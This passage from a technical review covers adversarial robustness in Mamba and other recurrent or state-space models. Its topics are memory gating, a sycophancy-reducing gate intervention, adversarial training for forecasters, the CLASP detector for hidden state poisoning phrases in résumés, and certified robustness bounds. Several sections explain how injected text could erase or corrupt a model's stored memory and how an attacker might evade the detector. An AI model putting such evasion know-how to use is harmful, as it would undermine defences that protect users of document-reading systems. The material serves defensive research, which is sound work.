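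The test was associative recall, in which Mamba reads a list of key–value pairs and has to return the value for a given key. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Fixed coordinates | Layers | 64 pairs | 128 pairs | 256 pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 98.4 | 81.8 | 36.0 | 72.1 |
| None | 4 | 99.2 | 82.1 | 33.5 | 71.6 |
| One at 1 | 2 | 99.8 | 94.7 | 56.4 | 83.6 |
| One at 0 | 2 | 98.4 | 81.4 | 36.6 | 72.1 |
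| One at 0 | 4 | 99.7 | 92.2 | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| Both | 2 | 99.2 | 95.5 | 54.7 | 83.2 |
| Both | 4 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 81.6 | 93.4 |

In four-layer models, polarization raised the average from 71.6% to 93.4%, mostly by improving recall from long lists. The coordinate at 0 made no difference in two-layer models but a large difference in four-layer models, which fits the explanation that over-smoothing builds up with depth.

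Better recall doesn't necessarily mean better resistance to attack. Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 noise results come from models without polarization, so they don't show whether polarization would have prevented Mamba's loss of 55 percentage points from a single row of noise.

The formulas suggest that fixing a coordinate's factor at 1 protects its old content from erasure but also makes contamination permanent. An attacker can normally erase old content by raising the step size, but this coordinate keeps its content at any step size. This would block the mechanism behind hidden state poisoning in that coordinate. The step size still scales the new write, though, so the attacker can add a large false value that will not decay as later text arrives. Small errors also accumulate, as in the last row of the first table.

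### Separate controls for erasing and writing

In Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a single number, β_t, controls both how much of the old value a token erases and how much of the new one it writes. With β_t = 0.8, the layer erases 80% of the old value and writes 80% of the new one, so it cannot write most of a new value while keeping most of the old one.

In Gated DeltaNet-2, Hatamizadeh and colleagues replace this number with two vectors. The erase gate b_t has one entry for each key coordinate, and the write gate w_t has one for each value coordinate:

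```
S_t = (I − k_t (b_t ⊙ k_t)ᵀ) Diag(α_t) S_{t-1} + k_t (w_t ⊙ v_t)ᵀ
```

If every entry of both gates equals β_t, the formula reduces to KDA. The researchers trained versions with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and tested whether the models could find one of several similar items in a text. At about 4,000 tokens, the purely recurrent model found the right item 37.8% of the time, compared with 28.0% for KDA. In a test with a single item whose value was hard to guess, it scored 89.8% at 2,000 tokens, compared with 63.2% for KDA, but its score fell to 31.8% at 4,000 tokens, where the older Gated DeltaNet scored 60.6%.

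Most of the gain came from the erase gate. Accuracy on the several-item test fell from 37.8% to 35.2% when Hatamizadeh and colleagues reduced the write gate to a single number, and to 30.6% when they did the same to the erase gate instead. These tests measure interference between harmless items, but an attacker would choose the interfering text to do as much damage as possible.

Separate gates could even give an attacker more options. The layer computes both gates from the current token, so whoever supplies the token influences them. In KDA, a token that erases a stored value must also write something in its place, but in Gated DeltaNet-2 a token could in principle produce an erase gate near 1 and a write gate near 0, which would remove the value without replacing it.

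The new formula also loses KDA's guarantee that erasing never lengthens the stored content. Suppose the key is (0.6, 0.8), the erase gate is (1, 0), and the stored content is (−0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The layer reads 0.6 × (−0.6) = −0.36 and subtracts −0.36 times the key, which leaves (−0.384, 1.088), with length 1.15. This is about the largest increase a single step can cause. The state still contracts if all the decay factors in α_t stay below 0.86, but a layer with a long memory needs factors much closer to 1.

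An operator can also adjust the gates without retraining the model. He, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* to stop language models from giving in to users who insist on a wrong answer. Their method, SPAE, first asks the model to quote the parts of the prompt that pressure it and the parts that contain relevant information. When the model then answers, SPAE multiplies the write gates of the pressure tokens by a factor such as 0.3 and moves those of the informative tokens closer to 1. It adjusts the attention weights in the full-attention layers similarly.

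On Qwen3.5-9B, which has both kinds of layer, the share of answers that followed the user's wrong claim fell from 24.5% to 6.0%, and the share that correctly used information in the prompt rose from 50.5% to 60.2%. Intervening on the same number of randomly chosen tokens raised the share that followed wrong claims from 24.5% to 30.2%, so the choice of tokens matters. Complete suppression reduced the share that followed wrong claims to 1.9%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 92.9% when the user's claim was correct.

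The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of suppressing write gates, because He and colleagues also applied the same factor to the attention layers. When they tested amplification, they varied the write gates alone. With no user pressure in the prompt, setting these gates to 1 raised the use of information from 59.3% to 67.6%.

In Gated DeltaNet, the write gate is the same number as KDA's β_t, so suppressing it limits both what a token writes and what it erases under its key, which would help against poisoning. But SPAE does not change the decay factor, so a suppressed token could still shrink the entire state. SPAE also relies on the model to detect the harmful passage, and a phrase that corrupts the model's memory could disrupt that detection too.

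Transformers allow more direct control. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) use learned gates to reduce attention to untrusted text. They note that this isn't directly compatible with linear attention, which has no explicit weight for each earlier token.

### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training changes the training examples but not the architecture. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) applies it to Spacetime, a state space model that predicts time series. In the paper's main example, the model predicts one customer's electricity use for the next 12 hours from the previous 84.

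The researchers assume an attacker who knows the forecaster, all the historical data, and the tampering detector, including its alarm threshold. The attacker can change the inputs by any amount that doesn't trigger more alarms than usual. The researchers first train the forecaster on clean data. They then repeatedly change a batch of inputs in the direction that increases the forecast error, stop when the detector would raise an alarm, and train the forecaster to give the correct forecast from the changed inputs.

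The electricity results don't include the original forecaster's error under attack, so they can't show how much the training helped. Three other datasets allow this comparison. The table gives the mean absolute error in each dataset's own units, with a detector based on a small convolutional network.

| Dataset | Clean data, before | Clean data, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
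| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0127 | 0.0692 | 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 7.35 | 12.06 | 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 | 366.1 | 380.3 | 367.2 |

After adversarial training, the error under attack fell by 5% for traffic, 16% for river flow and 3% for births. Only the traffic result looks like a gain in robustness, and it came with a 6% higher error on clean data. For river flow, the harm from the attack nearly doubled, from 1.44 of added error before adversarial training to 2.75 afterwards. The error under attack still fell because the clean error fell by almost a third. For births, the attack had almost no effect even before adversarial training. A control that continued training on clean data for the same number of steps would show how much of the improvement came from the extra training alone.

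Anand and Pappas also report that training against a detector-limited attacker gives about 10% more robustness than ordinary adversarial training on the electricity data. They base this on the error divided by the size of the attack, which was 0.35 compared with 0.39. But the detector-limited attacker made larger changes and caused an error of 225, compared with 154 for the ordinary attacker. A user of the forecasts would care about the error itself, and a detector that lets larger changes through isn't obviously an advantage.

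The attack used in training was also far from the worst case. In another experiment, the researchers rescaled the input by an amount calculated to stay below the threshold of a detector that measures forecast error. This needs no access to the forecaster, but it does need the true future values or a good estimate of them. On the three datasets, rescaling caused between 1.4 and 3.8 times as much error as the gradient attack. The forecasters in that comparison had no adversarial training, and training against the gradient attack may not protect against rescaling.

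The same work contains an analysis that applies to any linear state space forecaster. If H is the matrix that turns past inputs into forecasts, the worst perturbation of norm 1 changes the forecast by the largest singular value of H. The entries of H contain powers of the encoder's state matrix, with the highest powers for the oldest inputs. If the spectral radius of the state matrix is above 1, a longer look-back window can therefore make this worst-case change grow exponentially.

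To test this, Anand and Pappas trained small linear models on a noisy sine wave, and the worst error did grow with the window. However, the encoders in that test were stable, with spectral radii between 0.87 and 0.93, so encoder instability can't explain the growth.

### Detecting poisoned text

A system can also check a document for hidden state poisoning phrases before the main language model reads it. Le Mercier and colleagues built the CLASP detector to do this. CLASP runs the document through its own copy of Mamba and examines the 5,120-coordinate output vectors of 26 of the 64 blocks after each token.

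The researchers found 13 coordinates that are unusually active during attack phrases. CLASP records their values in the blocks where the effect is clear, which gives 45 numbers per token. It adds 14 summary statistics for each block, such as the mean and the length of the vector, for a total of 409 numbers per token. A set of decision trees then estimates the probability that the token belongs to an attack. CLASP flags the document if any token's probability exceeds a threshold.

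The data consisted of 2,483 résumés in three versions: the original, one with one or two attack phrases, and one with harmless phrases in the same places. There were 15 attack phrases and 15 harmless ones. The harmless phrases prevent CLASP from succeeding just by detecting an inserted line. The table gives the results for whole documents, in per cent, when CLASP uses the 200 most informative of the 409 numbers. Precision is the share of flagged documents that contain an attack, recall is the share of attacked documents that CLASP flags, and F1 combines the two.

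| Attack phrases in the test | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training, in new résumés | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| One phrase left out of training at a time | 96.9 | 97.7 | 96.3 |
| First group of five similar phrases left out | 94.3 | 95.2 | 93.5 |
| Second group left out | 98.3 | 97.9 | 98.7 |
| Third group left out | 82.2 | 81.8 | 82.6 |

The average F1 for the three groups of structurally new phrases is 91.6%. Even that is probably optimistic, because it uses the best threshold for each test. Those thresholds range from 0.89 to 0.99, and someone facing a new kind of attack couldn't know in advance which to use.

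A third of the documents in these tests were poisoned, which is much more than one would expect in practice. For phrases seen in training, the figures imply that CLASP wrongly flags about 0.4% of clean documents. At that rate, if one résumé in 100 were poisoned, more than a quarter of alarms would be false. At the error rates for the third group, more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Le Mercier and colleagues recommend human review of flagged documents, partly because the most common false alarms involve semicolons, dashes and the word "I", which some applicants use more than others.

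It isn't clear that CLASP detects memory corruption itself. It also tended to flag the harmless word "Write", which suggests it responds partly to vocabulary. The researchers gave the decision trees only one token's data at a time so that they couldn't memorise whole phrases. But Mamba's outputs also depend on earlier tokens, so these data can still carry traces of the phrase. A more direct test would be to run CLASP on new phrases with similar wording, only some of which damage recall, and check which ones it flags.

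Le Mercier and colleagues used only résumés and did not test an attacker who knows about the detector. Such an attacker could search for a phrase that damages the memory while keeping the 409 numbers close to normal. An earlier experiment on Mamba gives some reason to think this is possible, because how strongly a phrase overwrote the first block poorly predicted how much it harmed recall. CLASP does run quickly, at about 1,000 tokens per second, so an average résumé takes little more than a second.

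### Proving that no small change matters

Certification aims to prove that no change within a given budget can alter the prediction. A failed attack can't prove this, because a better attack might succeed. The verifier computes a set that contains every hidden state the attacker could produce, propagates it through the remaining steps, and checks whether the correct class scores highest for every state in the final set. The set usually also includes states the attacker can't produce, so an input can fail certification even when no attack exists.

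For the encoder h_t = 0.9 h_{t-1} + x_t, an interval does this exactly. When the state has more coordinates, intervals don't record how the coordinates depend on each other. Suppose each update rotates a two-coordinate state by 45 degrees, and the possible states form an upright square. The smallest upright box that contains the rotated square is 1.41 times as wide as the original. At the next step, the verifier rotates the whole box, including the corners that no real state can reach. After seven steps, the box is 11 times as wide as the original square, although the true set has only rotated.

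Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, avoid this by expressing the bounds as linear functions of the inputs. Linear operations such as the rotation then cause no loss, and only the nonlinear ones need approximation. For a plain RNN with the score w · h_T, the method works backwards from the output:

1. For each unit, find the range of values that can enter the hyperbolic tangent at that step.
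2. Draw one straight line above the curve and one below it over that range.
3. To bound the score from above, use the upper line wherever the unit raises the score and the lower line wherever it reduces it.
4. Replace h_T with its linear bound, which contains x_T and h_{T-1}. Repeat for h_{T-1} and so on, back to the first input.

The result has one separate term for each input:

```
score ≤ Λ_T W x_T + Λ_{T-1} W x_{T-1} + ... + Λ_1 W x_1 + constant

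Λ_T = w ⊙ (slopes at T),   Λ_{t-1} = (Λ_t U) ⊙ (slopes at t−1)
```

If the attacker can change each entry of x_t by at most ε, the term for step t can rise by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values in Λ_t W. Adding these amounts over all steps accounts for an attack on the whole sequence, while using only the amount for one step accounts for an attack on that step, so the method can certify one word or one hour at a time. The vectors Λ_t resemble the product of Jacobians that determines how fast an input's influence fades, but they use the slopes of the straight lines instead of the true slopes.

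Approximation error still builds up, because the lines fit less closely over a wider range. Two parallel lines can enclose the hyperbolic tangent with a vertical gap of about 0.02 for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, but the gap has to be at least 0.11 for inputs between −1 and 1. A loose bound at one step widens the range at the next, which loosens that step's bound too. LSTMs are also difficult because each update multiplies a gate by another quantity, so the verifier has to fit planes above and below a curved surface. Ko and colleagues call this coupling cross-nonlinearity.

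Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, find tighter planes with a verifier called PROVER. It samples 100 points on the surface, computes the plane that fits most closely below them, then lowers that plane just enough to stay below the whole surface. A second version computes five candidate planes for each operation and uses gradient descent to find the mixture that best supports the proof as a whole. In the paper's small example, the proof required the correct class to beat the other by a margin above zero. The first version guaranteed a margin of only −0.11, while the second guaranteed 0.01 and completed the proof.

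They tested both versions on LSTMs that read images of handwritten digits one horizontal slice at a time. Each pixel could change by up to 0.01. The table gives the percentage of 100 correctly classified images that each version certified, and the second version's average time per image.

| Slices | Units per layer | Layers | Single planes | Mixed planes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89 | 91 | 14.5 |
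| 4 | 32 | 2 | 73 | 92 | 29.1 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65 | 95 | 43.1 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 92 | 93 | 27.0 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95 | 95 | 52.4 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56 | 63 | 32.1 |

Larger layers did not lower the certified share, but going from four steps to seven reduced it from 91% to 63%. Ryou and colleagues attribute this drop to the error that accumulates from step to step. The two networks had similar accuracy, at 96.1% and 96.5%, but the seven-step network might also actually be less robust.

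They also used PROVER and POPQORN to certify each of the seven slices separately on ten images. PROVER certified larger changes for every slice. For the first slice, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image, compared with 65 and 348 seconds for the two versions of PROVER. With all three methods, the certified limits were smaller for early slices than for late ones.

One would expect the opposite from a network that forgets early inputs. Ryou and colleagues attribute the result to the verification method, because a change in the first slice passes through approximations at all seven steps, while a change in the last slice affects only the last step. The smaller limits for early slices therefore don't show that early inputs are more dangerous. The true limit for each slice lies between the largest change the verifier can certify and the smallest change that succeeds as an attack, so attacking each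 slice as strongly as possible would show how much of the pattern comes from the network rather than the method.

The longest sequences with reported certification rates were recordings of spoken digits, which an LSTM processed in about 15 steps on average. The LSTM had two layers of 32 units and classified the digits with 83.6% accuracy. With single planes, PROVER certified 86% of the recordings when the change was at most −90 decibels relative to the loudest point, and 70% at −80 decibels, which is a ten-thousandth of the peak. When the researchers used plain intervals for part of the sound processing before the LSTM, the rate at −80 decibels fell to 20%.

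For a network that distinguished 35 spoken words, the better version certified 75% at −110 decibels and 46% at −100 decibels, a hundred-thousandth of the peak. PROVER also handled a four-layer network with 256 units per layer on motion-sensor data, so network size is less of an obstacle than the number of steps. A hospital record has 48 steps, while a language model reads thousands of tokens.

A contracting encoder allows a much simpler proof, with a bound that doesn't weaken as the sequence gets longer. Suppose each update shrinks the difference between two states to at most λ times its size, with λ < 1, and changing an input by ε moves the new state by at most Lε. Then changing every input by up to ε moves the final state by at most Lε/(1 − λ). A linear classifier with weights w can't change its decision if its score is further from the threshold than this bound times the norm of w. But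 the proof requires contraction for all states and inputs, and the unconstrained networks that Miller and Hardt trained didn't have it.

Contraction also guarantees that even a large change, such as an inserted phrase, has little effect on the final state if it comes early enough. This follows from the same argument that reduces a contracting encoder to a sliding window. If λ is 0.8 and no input can contribute more than 1 to the length of the state vector, 31 untampered steps reduce the effect of any earlier tampering to at most 0.01. The effect of honest content from before those steps is limited to 0.01 too.
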